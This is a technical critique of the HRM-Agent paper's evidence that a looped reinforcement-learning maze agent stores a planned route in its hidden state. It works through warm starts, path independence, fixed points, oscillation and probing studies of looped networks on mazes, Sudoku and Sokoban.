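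The paper's definition of a relevant change is also too narrow. It includes only closures that block the shortest path, but an opening can also make a different route the shortest. In the two-route maze, opening the door cuts the journey from fourteen moves to ten. In the four rooms, moving the closed door shuts one doorway and opens another, so every closure comes with an opening.

A standard search program can find the shortest route before and after each door change, so it would be easy to separate the changes that alter the shortest route from those that don't. If the hidden state moved further only when the shortest route changed, the case that it contains a route would be considerably stronger, although return estimates would often change in the same cases.

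Even a properly sorted comparison would lack the most direct evidence of a planned path. Dang and Rawlinson measured how much the hidden states change in different conditions, and they interpreted those changes as signs of a path. They did not train a probe to predict which squares the agent would cross, so there is no decoded route to compare with the one it took. They also did not alter a hidden state to see whether the agent would take a different route.

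### Later work

Dang and Rawlinson posted the paper on 26 October 2025. In December 2025 its public record still listed only that version, and they do not appear to have published a follow-up since. The future work they describe is mostly about making the agent more capable, and it does not include decoding a route. They want to restore adaptive halting, switch to a different reinforcement learning method, simplify the network along the lines of the Tiny Recursive Model, and test the agent in mazes it can only partly see.

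Other groups have since looked for future moves in related agents. Rusch and colleagues trained probes on their looped agent and found that later box pushes became easier to predict as the loop went on. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison for a carried state. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, they trained Sokoban agents with and without a state that lasts between environment steps. Their agents make a single pass through their layers at each step instead of looping, so any work that continues after the first move has to continue in the carried state.

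Carrying the state greatly improved the agents' scores. With about the same computation per step, agents that carried their state did better at every budget Anokhin and colleagues tried, and they reached their best scores with only two to four layers. Agents that didn't carry their state gained from more layers, and at the largest budget they were still improving at sixteen.

Anokhin and colleagues then trained probes on two of the agents with a carried state to predict which way each agent would move at each square. They set the probes so that about 93% of the predicted moves were correct, then counted how many of each agent's actual moves the probes predicted. At the start of a level, this count was higher for the four-layer agent than for the two-layer agent. Over the next few environment steps, the two-layer agent's count caught up. The two agents played almost equally well. The researchers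 consider this pattern consistent with the two-layer agent continuing its planning from one move to the next.

That is close to what Dang and Rawlinson believe HRM-Agent does, and here the evidence includes predictions of particular moves. It makes their hypothesis more plausible, since a carried state can evidently contain information about later moves that builds up as the agent walks. But a bad push in Sokoban has worse consequences than a wrong turn in their mazes, so working out moves well in advance is more useful in Sokoban.

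## Why two nearby states need not share a plan

Four of the HRM-Agent results seem to favour a stored path:

- After one pass, a carried state is closer to its final value than a reset state is.
- For a carried state, that distance is larger if a door has just changed.
- In the random maze, carried states settle sooner.
- Carrying the state affects the distance more than a door change does.

A stored route would explain all four, but so would several things unrelated to routes, the simplest of which requires only one number.

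### A warm start in one number

A method that improves its answer step by step usually finishes sooner if it starts near the final answer. In a warm start, the method begins from the solution to a similar, earlier problem.

Consider a "network" whose hidden state is a single number z and whose input is a single number x. On each pass it applies the rule:

```
z ← 0.5z + x
```

The fixed point is 2x, because half of 2x plus x is 2x again. Subtracting 2x from both sides shows what a pass does to the distance from the fixed point:

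```
new z − 2x = 0.5 × (old z − 2x)
```

So each pass halves the distance. Suppose x stays at 1.00 until z has settled at 2.00, and then x moves to 1.05. The answer is now 2.10. A carried z starts from 2.00, while a reset z starts from zero:

| Passes | Carried z | Distance from 2.10 | Reset z | Distance from 2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0000 | 0.1000 | 0.0000 | 2.1000 |
| 1 | 2.0500 | 0.0500 | 1.0500 | 1.0500 |
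| 2 | 2.0750 | 0.0250 | 1.5750 | 0.5250 |
| 4 | 2.0938 | 0.0063 | 1.9688 | 0.1313 |
| 8 | 2.0996 | 0.0004 | 2.0918 | 0.0082 |

The carried z needs four passes to come within 0.01 of the answer, and the reset z needs eight. The squared distances after one pass, which correspond to the first point on the HRM-Agent convergence curves, are:

| | x still 1.00 | x now 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried | 0 | 0.0025 |
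| Reset | 1.0000 | 1.1025 |

This example shows all four results: the carried state starts closer, a change in the input increases its distance, it settles sooner, and carrying matters far more than whether x changed. (The two reset values differ only because 1.05 is larger than 1.00. If x had fallen to 0.95, the reset distance would have gone down.) Yet z only ever contains a running estimate of twice the input. A value map or a set of return estimates could benefit from a warm start in the same way.

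More generally, if each pass multiplies the distance by a factor ρ below one, a closer start saves a predictable number of passes. Li, Lu and Ni (2026), in *FlyingStart*, give the formula for looped language models. With d for the starting distance, it is:

```
passes saved = log(d_reset / d_carried) / log(1 / ρ)
```

In the one-number example, the distances are 2.1 and 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, so the formula predicts a saving of 4.4 passes, and the actual saving was four. Li and colleagues tested the formula on four language models. For the main one, they predicted that a better starting state would save 1.8 passes per token (a word or part of a word), and it saved 1.7. The state approached its fixed point at the same rate from both starting points.

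The formula can be used to check whether HRM-Agent settles faster only because it starts closer. One could estimate ρ from the curves, calculate how many passes the head start should save, and compare that with the number actually saved. If carrying the state saved more passes than the formula predicts, it would have to be changing how the network computes as well as where it starts. That still wouldn't show what the state contains.

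The formula assumes that every pass brings the state closer to its fixed point. HRM-Agent's slow state in the four rooms doesn't behave this way, because its distance from the fixed point peaks at recurrent step 4. The one-number rule cannot produce such a peak, but a rule with two numbers can. For example, the rules h ← 0.5h + 2l and l ← 0.5l, applied together, both settle at zero. If h starts at 0 and l at 1, h goes through 2, 2, 1.5 and 1 on its way back to 0. h starts at its final value and moves away only because l has not settled yet. A peak can therefore occur without a plan, though the one in HRM-Agent may have another cause.

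### Warm starts in video and text

Warm starts also speed up real networks that don't plan anything. In *Deep Equilibrium Optical Flow Estimation* (2022), Bai, Geng and colleagues trained a network to estimate how far each pixel moves between two video frames. The network searches for a fixed point of a repeated computation, and that fixed point includes the estimated motion. When they started each search from the fixed point for the previous frame, the network ran about 1.6 times as fast. They explain that neighbouring frames are very similar, with perhaps a few objects moving in front of a background that hardly changes.

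This network has no goal and takes no actions, and the motion it estimates has already happened. It still has much in common with a carried HRM-Agent, which also sees a scene that barely changes between observations.

But warm starts don't always work, which somewhat supports Dang and Rawlinson. Li and colleagues tried starting each token from the previous token's final state in Geiping and colleagues' looped language model. They measured each start's distance from the new fixed point, as a multiple of the fixed point's own size. The distance was 1.17 for a random start and 1.09 for the copied state, which was only slightly closer. In a looped version of the Llama language model, the copied state was further away than a random one, at 1.38 against 1.00.

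Neighbouring words evidently lead to very different fixed points, so reusing old states might not have helped HRM-Agent either. It did help, so the model's final states at neighbouring environment steps probably have much in common. They might share a route, but they might instead share the position of the walls.

The language models also show the opposite problem, where distant states share information. Li and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the new fixed point from the previous token's state. In Geiping and colleagues' model, its predictions scored between 0.72 and 0.83, well below the 1.09 for the copied state. The old state therefore contained useful information about the new one, even though the two were not close.

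If an agent stored its route relative to its own position, as in "two squares ahead, then left", every entry would shift after each move, so successive states might be far apart even while the agent kept to one route. A small distance between successive states is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a plan that lasts from move to move.

### Whether the starting state affects the answer

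In the one-number example, carrying z forward changes how quickly it reaches 2.10, but z reaches 2.10 from any start. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a computation like this path independent. (The "path" is the series of states the network goes through, not a route in a maze.)

To test for this, they run a network on two inputs until it settles, swap the two final states, and run it again on the original inputs. For each input, the score is the cosine of the angle between the old and new final states. A score of 1 means that the network reached the same answer again despite starting from the solution to a different problem.

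Anil and colleagues trained networks on 9 by 9 mazes and reported scores for two of them on 13 by 13 mazes. One scored 1.00 and had an accuracy of 100%, while the other scored 0.32 and had an accuracy of 87%. When the researchers searched for starting states that would make the networks fail, the second network's accuracy fell to zero, while the first's stayed at 100%. So a maze network can be of either kind, and HRM-Agent's high success rate doesn't show which kind it is.

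This difference matters for what Dang and Rawlinson call continuity of intent. If HRM-Agent is path independent and loops for long enough, starting from its previous state saves time, but it would have reached the same final state from a random vector, so it isn't sticking to an earlier decision. If HRM-Agent is path dependent, its previous state could influence which of two equally short routes it settles on, and that would be much closer to continuing a plan.

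An experiment by Anil and colleagues gives some reason to expect carried agents to be path independent. On another task, they started half of the training examples from random noise instead of zeros, and the networks became more path independent. Training a carried agent is similar, because the agent starts from a different state at almost every environment step. A reset agent's starting state doesn't vary, because Dang and Rawlinson reset it to the same random vector each time.

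A path-independent network can still store a route. Anil and colleagues trained their maze networks to output the shortest path, so when one of them succeeds, its final state must represent that path. The path-independent network reaches this state even when it starts from the solution to another maze, so it does not inherit the route from its starting state. The swapping test would help to show whether HRM-Agent reuses a path from its previous move. A high score would indicate that carrying the state over affects only the speed, but it would not show what the final state contains.

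### A new observation at every move

A door change alters the observation, which enters the network at every fast update, so we would expect the hidden state to change even if the door is nowhere near the agent's route.

The agent's own moves also change the observation. When Dang and Rawlinson call the environment unchanged, they mean that no door has opened or closed. Even then, the agent has usually moved to a different square.

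To see how far this alone could take us, imagine a network that does nothing except remember what it sees. It has a vector for each of the 121 cells in the observation. On every pass, each vector moves halfway towards a fixed vector for the symbol now in that cell. Suppose the vectors for different symbols are unrelated, which puts the mean squared error between them at about 2, as in the earlier calculation for rescaled vectors. After one pass, a cell whose symbol has changed is halfway to its new value, and its squared distance is a quarter of 2, or 0.5. Averaging over all 121 cells gives:

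| | Cells that differ at the start | Distance after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Carried, no door change | 2 (the square the agent left and the one it entered) | 0.008 |
| Carried, one door changes in the random maze | 3 | 0.012 |
| Carried, the closed door moves in the four rooms | 4 | 0.017 |
| Reset | 121 | 0.5 |

This network also reproduces the main results. A door change makes the distance 1.5 to 2 times as large, while resetting the state makes it about 60 times as large. The network has no information about where the goal is relative to the agent, and it could not select a move.

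HRM-Agent does more than store its observation, since it reaches the goal. But its hidden states probably include some record of the walls and doors, which would contribute to the distances between those states whatever else they contain.

A simple control is to show an agent the same observation twice. This happens naturally when the agent walks into an obstacle and no door moves, or an experimenter could arrange it. If the loop had fully settled each time, the distance between the two carried states would be near zero, whatever they represent. Any remaining distance would measure how far the loop was from settling, and an experimenter could subtract it from the other measurements.

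The reset agents provide another check. They start from the same vector every time and have no memory of the previous observation, so they cannot detect that a door has just changed. If the reset curves with and without door changes differ, the two groups of environment steps must differ in some other way, such as where the agent tends to be. The gap for carried agents would have to be larger than this one to suggest an effect of the door change itself.

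These controls would remove some background from the measurements but would not distinguish a record of the doors from a planned route. Sorting the door changes by whether they alter the shortest route would distinguish the two only if both groups changed the same number of symbols. The copying network's hidden state would then move equally far in both groups.

### Comparing separately trained networks

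The rival explanations so far have been about what the states contain. Another weakness is that the carried and reset agents being compared are separately trained networks.

Even if HRM-Agent keeps HRM's rescaling, states for different mazes could be more alike in one network than in another. Suppose most of each vector in one network is the same whatever the maze, so the vectors for two unrelated mazes typically have a cosine of 0.95. By the earlier formula, 2 − 2 cos θ, they are 0.1 apart. In a network with a typical cosine of 0.2, they are 1.6 apart.

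In the first network, two states 0.1 apart would be no more alike than the states for any two mazes, whereas in the second they would be exceptionally close.

This is a realistic worry for HRM-Agent because Dang and Rawlinson were concerned that its carried states might not vary enough. If so, the distances between states would be small even when the states did not share a plan.

One remedy is to divide every distance by the typical distance between unrelated mazes in the same network. The first network above would then score 1 and the second about 0.06. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses a different scale-free measure, which counts a token as converged once each further update changes its hidden state by less than 2% of that state's size. However, a network could meet this threshold simply by changing slowly.

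A better solution is to test one network instead of comparing two. One could reset a carried agent's state to a random vector partway through an episode, then compare how it settles on the same observation from the reset state and from its carried state. This would be a fair test because a carried agent already starts every episode from a random vector. The first step of each recorded episode already provides some of the data.

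*Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (2026) makes a similar comparison in another kind of looped network. It starts a single network from six different states and measures how far each run is from a reference state, relative to the reference state's size. It measures the distance between predictions separately, which is useful because two states can differ without affecting the output.

If the carried state still started much closer in a test like this, separate training could not be the reason. The warm start or the similarity of the observations could still explain it.

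### The features that dominate squared error

The mean squared error gives equal weight to each of the 7,744 numbers in a hidden state, so features that vary a lot contribute far more to the total than features that vary a little. But how much a feature varies is a poor guide to how much it matters.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) demonstrated this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks that compute two unrelated facts about a string of bits. The easy fact is the value of a particular bit, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other bits is odd. Each fact determined one of the two outputs, and the trained networks got both right on strings they had not seen.

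The hidden states nevertheless reflected mostly the easy fact. *Representation biases* (2025), an overview of this work by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, reports that the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the hard fact accounted for about 5%. Changing only the easy fact would therefore typically add about ten times as much squared distance between two states as changing only the hard one.

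In a maze, the positions of the walls, doors and agent are easy features because the observation gives them directly, while a route is a hard feature because it depends on many cells at once. If HRM-Agent has the same bias toward easy features, the distances between its hidden states may mostly reflect the layout. If, for example, the route accounts for 5% of the variance, replacing the route alone with an unrelated one would move the state only 5% as far, in squared distance, as switching to an unrelated maze.

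This could weaken Dang and Rawlinson's case as easily as strengthen it. A complete change of plan might barely show in the curves, while a minor change in the layout might stand out.

It is not known whether HRM-Agent has this bias. Lampinen and colleagues found it in several kinds of network, including transformers, but some combinations of task and design weakened or even reversed it. The order of learning also affected it, and the gap narrowed when they taught a network the hard feature first. An agent that learned to recognise walls long before it learned to find distant goals might therefore have an especially strong bias towards the layout.

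The variance in HRM's states is uneven. Wang and colleagues calculated the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions over which the states spread. On Sudoku, it was about 90 for the slow state, z_H, and 30 for the fast state, z_L. An untrained HRM had a ratio of about 41 for both, so training changed how each state spreads. Equal distances in z_H and z_L may therefore reflect changes of different sizes in what the two states represent.

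Comparing whole networks by their distances can be misleading too. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by which inputs had similar representations in each. A network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked much like one trained only on the easy task, which had never learned the hard one. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), researchers trained 64 looped transformers that all had perfect accuracy on inputs of lengths seen in training. On longer inputs, some still succeeded and others failed completely, and the similarity of their hidden states late in the loop was unrelated to which ones succeeded. Two networks can evidently settle in similar ways after learning quite different things. HRM-Agent's curves still have some value, because they also cover the early passes, where more is happening.

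There are several ways to stop the largest features from dominating, each with a drawback. Rescaling the states so that every direction has the same variance would magnify noise along with any faint signal of a route. Measuring the change in Q-values instead of the state would ignore everything that has no effect on the next move, which might include a change of route that begins several moves later. The most relevant measure would be the distance along directions that represent later moves, but finding those directions requires a probe.

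### Large changes that a median hides

A median can hide large but uncommon changes of plan, so plotting higher percentiles would also help, such as the distance that only one environment step in ten exceeds. If HRM-Agent replaces its route after some door changes and keeps it after others, the distances might fall into two separate groups.

Large distances would still need a closer look. In the random maze, each of the five doors has a 5% chance of opening or closing at every environment step. At least one door changes in about 23% of steps, and two or more change in a tenth of those. The largest tenth of the distances after a door change could therefore come mainly from steps in which several doors changed. Checking this would require comparing steps with the same number of changed doors.

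Medians can also hide detours. Suppose the distances in three runs are 1, 3, 1, 1; 1, 1, 3, 1; and 1, 1, 1, 3. Each run moves away from its final state once, but the median is 1 at every step. The peak at recurrent step 4 in the four rooms does show up in the median, so a handful of unusual replans cannot have caused it. Something in the network's regular schedule of updates is a more likely cause.

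### How much the rivals weaken the evidence

Dang and Rawlinson could correctly reply that this is all compatible with a stored path. A warm start could carry forward a route, among other things. An agent's state could hold a record of the walls, a few large features that dominate the squared error, and a planned route at once.

However, an observation supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that HRM-Agent stores a route, and expects these four results with 95% probability if it does and 90% if it doesn't. Seeing the results should raise their estimate only to about 51%. These figures are invented, but the one-number network and the copying network both give good reason to think the results would be likely even without a stored route.

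The results are some evidence that HRM-Agent keeps a plan from move to move. This would have been harder to believe if the carried state had started no closer than a reset one, as nearly happened with the language model. But the carried state would also start closer in many agents without a plan.

The table lists the results each explanation predicts and what could distinguish it from a stored route. The last three rows describe problems with the comparison or the measurement, which could occur together with any of the others.

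| Explanation | Carried state starts closer | Door change adds distance | Carried state settles sooner | Carrying matters more than doors | What would separate it from a stored route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | Yes | Yes, if the route changes | Yes | Yes, if most door changes leave the route alone | |
| Warm start with other contents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Decoding the agent's later moves from the state |
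| Similar observations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Comparing door changes of equal size that do and do not alter the shortest route |
| Separately trained networks | Possibly | No, because both curves come from the same networks | Possibly | Possibly | Resetting the state of a carried agent |
| High-variance features | Yes, if they persist between moves | Yes, if they record the doors | Yes, if they persist between moves | Yes, if they mostly record the fixed layout | Measuring distance only along directions that represent later moves |
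| Use of medians | No | No, but they can hide how large the effect is | No | Possibly, by hiding large replans | Plotting all the distances, grouped by whether the shortest route changed |

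## Why a settled state need not be a finished plan

Dang and Rawlinson compared every hidden state with the last one the network computed before it moved, so a state close to the last one counts as nearly finished. But HRM-Agent stops after a fixed number of recurrent steps, whether or not it has finished a plan.

Two networks whose states are each a single number illustrate the problem. In the first, the state rises by 1 on every pass, indefinitely. In the second, it halves on every pass and so approaches zero.

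| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Squared distance to last state | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared change since previous pass | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halving state | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Squared distance to last state | 225 | 49 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared change since previous pass | | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Both distance curves flatten as they fall to zero, although the rising state never slows down. The size of the change from one pass to the next, called the residual, distinguishes the two. It is zero only at a fixed point. Anyone with HRM-Agent's recorded states could calculate the residual, but the published curves do not show it.

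### Settling on a wrong answer

A residual of zero would still leave open whether the network had found the right answer. Ren and Liu examined this in HRM on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus of which it solves 55%. They followed the hidden state from segment to segment, plotted each run in the two directions of greatest variation, and found four kinds of trajectory:

- HRM finds the solution within a few segments and stays there.
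- The state lingers around one point for many segments, then leaps to the solution.
- The state wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
- The state converges to a fixed point, but the answer it gives is wrong.

A convergence curve for the last kind could look just like one for a success.

For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started HRM from many states around a correct fixed point and a false one. HRM reached the solution in one or two segments when it started nearer the correct point, but stayed trapped for many segments or permanently when it started nearer the false one. They suspect that false fixed points are grids with few rule violations, where any move towards the solution first adds a few more. In the example they plotted, the number of repeated digits rises slightly on the way from the false point to the true one, though they think it premature to say that HRM minimises this number.

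For a maze agent, a false fixed point might be a route through a door that has just closed. That route would still be a plan, though a bad one, so false fixed points are not evidence against the idea that the state holds a route. They do make small distances harder to interpret. A carried state starts near the previous answer, so if that answer has become a false fixed point, the state may hardly move. An agent stuck on an outdated route would then look the same on the plots as one that sensibly kept its plan. HRM-Agent's success rate suggests that the agent rarely gets stuck this way or that the next observation usually frees it.

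### Answers that do not last

HRM can also reach the right answer and then lose it. When Ren and Liu gave it Sudokus with only one row or one cell left to fill, it held a stable solution only about 75% of the time. It got some of the one-cell puzzles wrong in every segment, which is possible because nothing in its design forces it to preserve the digits it was given. But on the hard test puzzles, it kept its solutions once it found them.

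Ren and Liu blame the training, which used only very hard puzzles and so gave HRM little practice at leaving a nearly complete grid alone. They added easier copies of the training puzzles, with some answers filled in. This eliminated the failures on simple puzzles and raised accuracy on the hard ones to 59.9%.

When HRM loses a correct answer, its last state is worse than an earlier one, but the convergence measurement ranks the last state higher. It scores the correct state as unfinished because the network later moved away from it. This kind of instability also accounts for most of HRM's failures on Maze-Hard, even though HRM usually finds the route within its first few segments.

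HRM-Agent may be less prone to this problem. As the agent moves, it trains on observations from all over the maze, including many only a step or two from the goal, which is similar to mixing in easier puzzles. Running a trained agent's loop for longer on one observation would show whether its Q-values remain stable.

### Smooth curves from sudden jumps

In Ren and Liu's tests, the error on a single puzzle dropped quickly to a fairly low level, stayed there for many segments, and then either fell suddenly to zero or never did. The sudden drops came at different times on different puzzles, so the error averaged over all the puzzles fell smoothly from segment to segment, as if each segment improved the answer a little.

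HRM-Agent's curves show medians, which behave a little differently. If every run had the same plateau, the median would drop abruptly once half of the runs had jumped. But if the plateaus differ in height, the median can fall smoothly too. Here each of five runs jumps straight to its final state:

| Distance to the final state | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
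| Run A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Run D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Run E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The median falls by one at each step until it reaches zero, but no run does anything gradual.

So a smooth median curve is not evidence that HRM-Agent builds a path piece by piece, although Dang and Rawlinson's phrase "constructing a representation of the path" suggests that it does. The faster convergence of carried states is also ambiguous. Carrying the state might speed up every run a little, or it might leave a larger share of runs with nothing to change while the rest take as long as before. Plotting individual runs would distinguish these two possibilities.

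HRM-Agent may not make sudden jumps. On Maze-Hard, Ren and Liu rarely saw a long plateau followed by a jump, and they suggest that mazes may be easier than Sudokus.

### States that never come to rest

Some looped networks settle into a repeating cycle of hidden states rather than a single state. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 passes and measured how far each layer's output was from its output on the last pass. In three of the models, this distance shrank quickly, but each layer settled at its own fixed point. The hidden state therefore kept changing from layer to layer, and it looked constant only when measured after the same layer each time.

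HRM could do something similar. Its fast state, z_L, gets two updates per cycle, and it might alternate between two values while ending every cycle at the same one. A plot of its distance to the final state would then show movement even though the network had settled.

The fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting. Unlike the others, it does not receive the input again on every pass. Blayney and colleagues found that, in untrained networks, most designs settled when they received the input again on each pass, and none settled without it. HRM receives the input again at every fast update, which should make it more likely to settle.

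In their looped language model, Geiping and colleagues noticed that the hidden states for some tokens circled in orbits, while others drifted steadily in one direction, perhaps as a way of counting passes. Blayney and colleagues searched for these patterns in the same model and found them in only about 0.02% of tokens in a set of maths questions. Adding a long set of instructions before each question raised the figure to 0.14%. Both figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by inspecting the trajectories.

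Oscillation near a solution seems to be more common. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) found that HRM's state often spirals slowly towards its fixed point, while FPRM's state flips from one side of its fixed point to the other. FPRM is a looped transformer from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026), designed to stop once its state is close to a fixed point.

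Park and Rusch removed the oscillating part of the state once, near a solution, and then let the network run normally. The network settled sooner and gave the same answer. They estimate that a typical HRM run would settle in 672 layer evaluations without the oscillation, compared with 768 with it.

The oscillation sometimes contributes to the answer, though. Halving FPRM's flipping motion from early in the run, before the answer had stabilised, lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points. Removing a similar amount of other motion had no clear effect, and neither did halving the flips after the answer had stabilised. A distance between states therefore includes both motion that contributes to the answer and motion that does not.

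Park and Rusch also built a network in which each cell's vector can rotate without affecting the output. A variant in which all the vectors shared a single rotation solved 91.3% of the Sudokus, but its state never became still enough to trigger the stopping rule. HRM-Agent has similar freedom because it reduces about 7,700 numbers in z_H to four Q-values, so many changes to those numbers could leave the Q-values unchanged.

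### Maze solvers that settle and maze solvers that don't

For mazes, the best evidence comes from *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026), which compares two looped networks of the same size. Both were trained to output the solution to 9 by 9 mazes with a single route. PI-Net, which comes from work by Anil and colleagues, was trained with varied starting states and numbers of passes to encourage it to reach the same result from any starting state. DT-Net was run for a random number of passes during training, then taught to reach the solution from the resulting state.

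Knutson and colleagues ran both networks for 3,400 passes on 100 mazes of each size and examined the last 400 passes. PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze, but DT-Net did so on only 15 of the 100 smallest mazes and on none of the larger ones. DT-Net usually ended up alternating between two states, so its residual stayed constant and well above zero.

With 3,000 passes, DT-Net nevertheless solved every test maze up to 99 by 99, whereas PI-Net began to fail above 59 by 59. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between the long-run behavior of a network's state and whether its answer was right. Both states in DT-Net's cycle must decode to the correct route, so a network's state can represent a complete route without ever settling.

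In mazes with loops, a network's answer can stop changing without being a route. Neither network had seen such mazes in training. DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. Like dead-end filling, DT-Net left whole loops marked in its answer, and running it for more than 30 passes did not help.

### Networks in which settling goes with solving

In some networks, convergence is a good sign that the answer is correct. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) set out to train networks whose stable states are correct solutions. They start each training run from a random state and add a little noise on every pass, so that the network learns to reach the solution from many different states. Across different numbers of passes and restarts, smaller residuals were associated with fewer wrong answers.

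Their accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 2.6% to 99.8%, but only part of that gain came from shaping where the network settles:

| Network and test procedure | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| 42 different blocks of layers, each used once | 2.6% |
| Two blocks, repeated 21 times | 32.6% |
| 16 times as much looping, with training corrections along the way | 74.7% |
| Separate fast and slow states, and learned halting during training | 84.8% |
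| Random starting states and noise in training | 86.4% |
| 64 segments at test time instead of 16 | 93.0% |
| 128 runs from different starting states | 99.8% |

Random starts and noise had a much larger effect on mazes with a unique solution, raising accuracy from 44.9% to 82.2%. Longer runs and restarts then raised it to 93.0%.

The restarts directly test the link between settling and solving. Huang and colleagues picked the run with the smallest residual over its last few steps and used its answer. In their trained networks, this worked at least as well as a majority vote among the runs. In the Tiny Recursive Model without their changes to training, it could do worse than a vote, because some runs had settled firmly on wrong answers.

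Other results suggest that the link depends on training. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% on Maze-Hard for a network trained to reach a fixed point. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) adds a training penalty that draws correct predictions towards states where the network settles. But a network designed to stop at fixed points can still stop at the wrong one. In Park and Rusch's tests, FPRM halted on a wrong answer in 8.9% of Sudokus.

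HRM-Agent's Q-learning includes no explicit pressure of this kind, though the varied starting states of its carried agents may have a similar effect.

### What convergence can establish

Under certain conditions, a small residual guarantees that a state is close to a fixed point. Suppose that, near the fixed point, each pass multiplies distances by at most L, where L is less than one. Huang and colleagues then give this bound:

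```
distance to the fixed point ≤ residual / (1 − L)
```

In the one-number warm start, L was 0.5. When z was 2.050, the next pass moved it by 0.025, so it could be at most 0.050 from its fixed point. It was exactly that far away, since the fixed point was 2.100. If L were 0.99, a state that moved by the same amount could be as far as 2.5 from its fixed point. A state that is barely moving may therefore still be far from its fixed point, especially in a network that converges slowly.

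If the state is close enough to a fixed point, further passes will hardly change it or the move the agent picks. The bound does not depend on what the state represents. Value iteration on the two-route maze ends at a fixed point that contains a value for every square but no route. A stored route or the plain copy of the observation from the earlier example could also be a fixed point, and all three would give a residual of zero.

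Convergence is more informative when people can read the state directly. In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, a 2026 paper on fixed-point models, every intermediate state consists of probabilities for the symbols in each cell, so anyone can read it as an answer. The models still settle on a wrong grid for a few Sudokus, but checking the grid against the rules reveals the mistake. HRM-Agent's final state can't be read this way, so looking for a route in it would require a probe.

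## Decoding future moves from the hidden state

To test for a plan with a probe, a researcher runs a trained agent on many levels and saves its hidden states. The researcher labels each state with a later move, such as "the fifth move from now is up", and trains the probe to predict these labels. The test must use levels the probe did not train on, because two states from the same level share walls and often most of a route. Rodrigues and Kang trained some of their HRM probes on 800 mazes and tested them on 200 others.

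A second probe of the same kind is trained to predict the same moves from the input alone. The layout of a maze determines its shortest routes, so this probe can predict some later moves without using the network's hidden state. Only the first probe's accuracy beyond the second's can be due to the network's own computation.

### Looped Actor

In September 2026, Rusch and colleagues ran this test on Looped Actor, their looped transformer that learns from rewards. Looped Actor closely resembles HRM-Agent in many ways and has nearly the same number of parameters (about 500,000). It has a single hidden state, which two transformer layers update on every loop, and it receives the input again each time.

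Looped Actor's stopping rule uses the KL divergence to measure how much the action probabilities change from one loop to the next:

```
D = Σ p_old(a) × log( p_old(a) / p_new(a) )      stop when D < 0.001
```

Suppose one move has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each. If the next loop shifts one percentage point from one of the three to the most likely move, D is about 0.0006 and the agent moves. If it shifts five points, D is about 0.02 and the network keeps looping, up to a limit of 16 loops in training.

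Looped Actor's training corrects every loop, whereas HRM-Agent's corrects only the last pass. The hidden state must also support an estimate of future reward, which is used in training to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. Looped Actor keeps no state between environment steps, so it resembles the HRM-Agent variant with a reset state and cannot show whether a plan lasts from one move to the next.

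The probes used Boxoban, a collection of Sokoban levels on 10-by-10 boards. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Looped Actor solved about twice as many levels as a transformer with 16 separate copies of its layers.

Rusch and colleagues took 50,000 levels that the agent had not trained on, half of them from a harder set. They used a search program to find the shortest solutions and recorded the box pushes in order. With four boxes and four directions, there are 16 candidates for each push. The researchers trained separate probes for eight of the pushes, from the next one to the sixteenth, and for the hidden state after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 loops. Each small attentive probe read all 101 vectors in the hidden state and learned which ones to weight most heavily. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the corresponding push in an optimal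 solution.

| Accuracy | Next push | Fourth push | Sixteenth push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among 16 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Random choice among pushes that hit no obstacle | 0.42 | – | – |
| Probe on the input | 0.27 | – | 0.16 |
| Probe after 1 loop | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Probe after 16 loops | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The result for the next push is strong. The agent often has to walk around a box before pushing it, so the next push may be several moves away. By the last loop, the probe also does much better than choosing at random among the possible pushes, so the state must contain information about which pushes are good.

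The probe on the input is a weak baseline, though. It does worse than choosing at random among the possible pushes, so it has not learned to rule out the impossible ones. A network could beat it on the next push just by computing where the boxes can move.

For the sixteenth push, the probe's accuracy is 0.14 higher after 16 loops than on the input. The first loop adds 0.11 of that gain, and the other fifteen add only 0.03. If the agent were extending a route push by push, the later loops should help more with distant pushes. The information gained in the first loop may be much broader, such as which box is furthest from a target and which way it needs to go.

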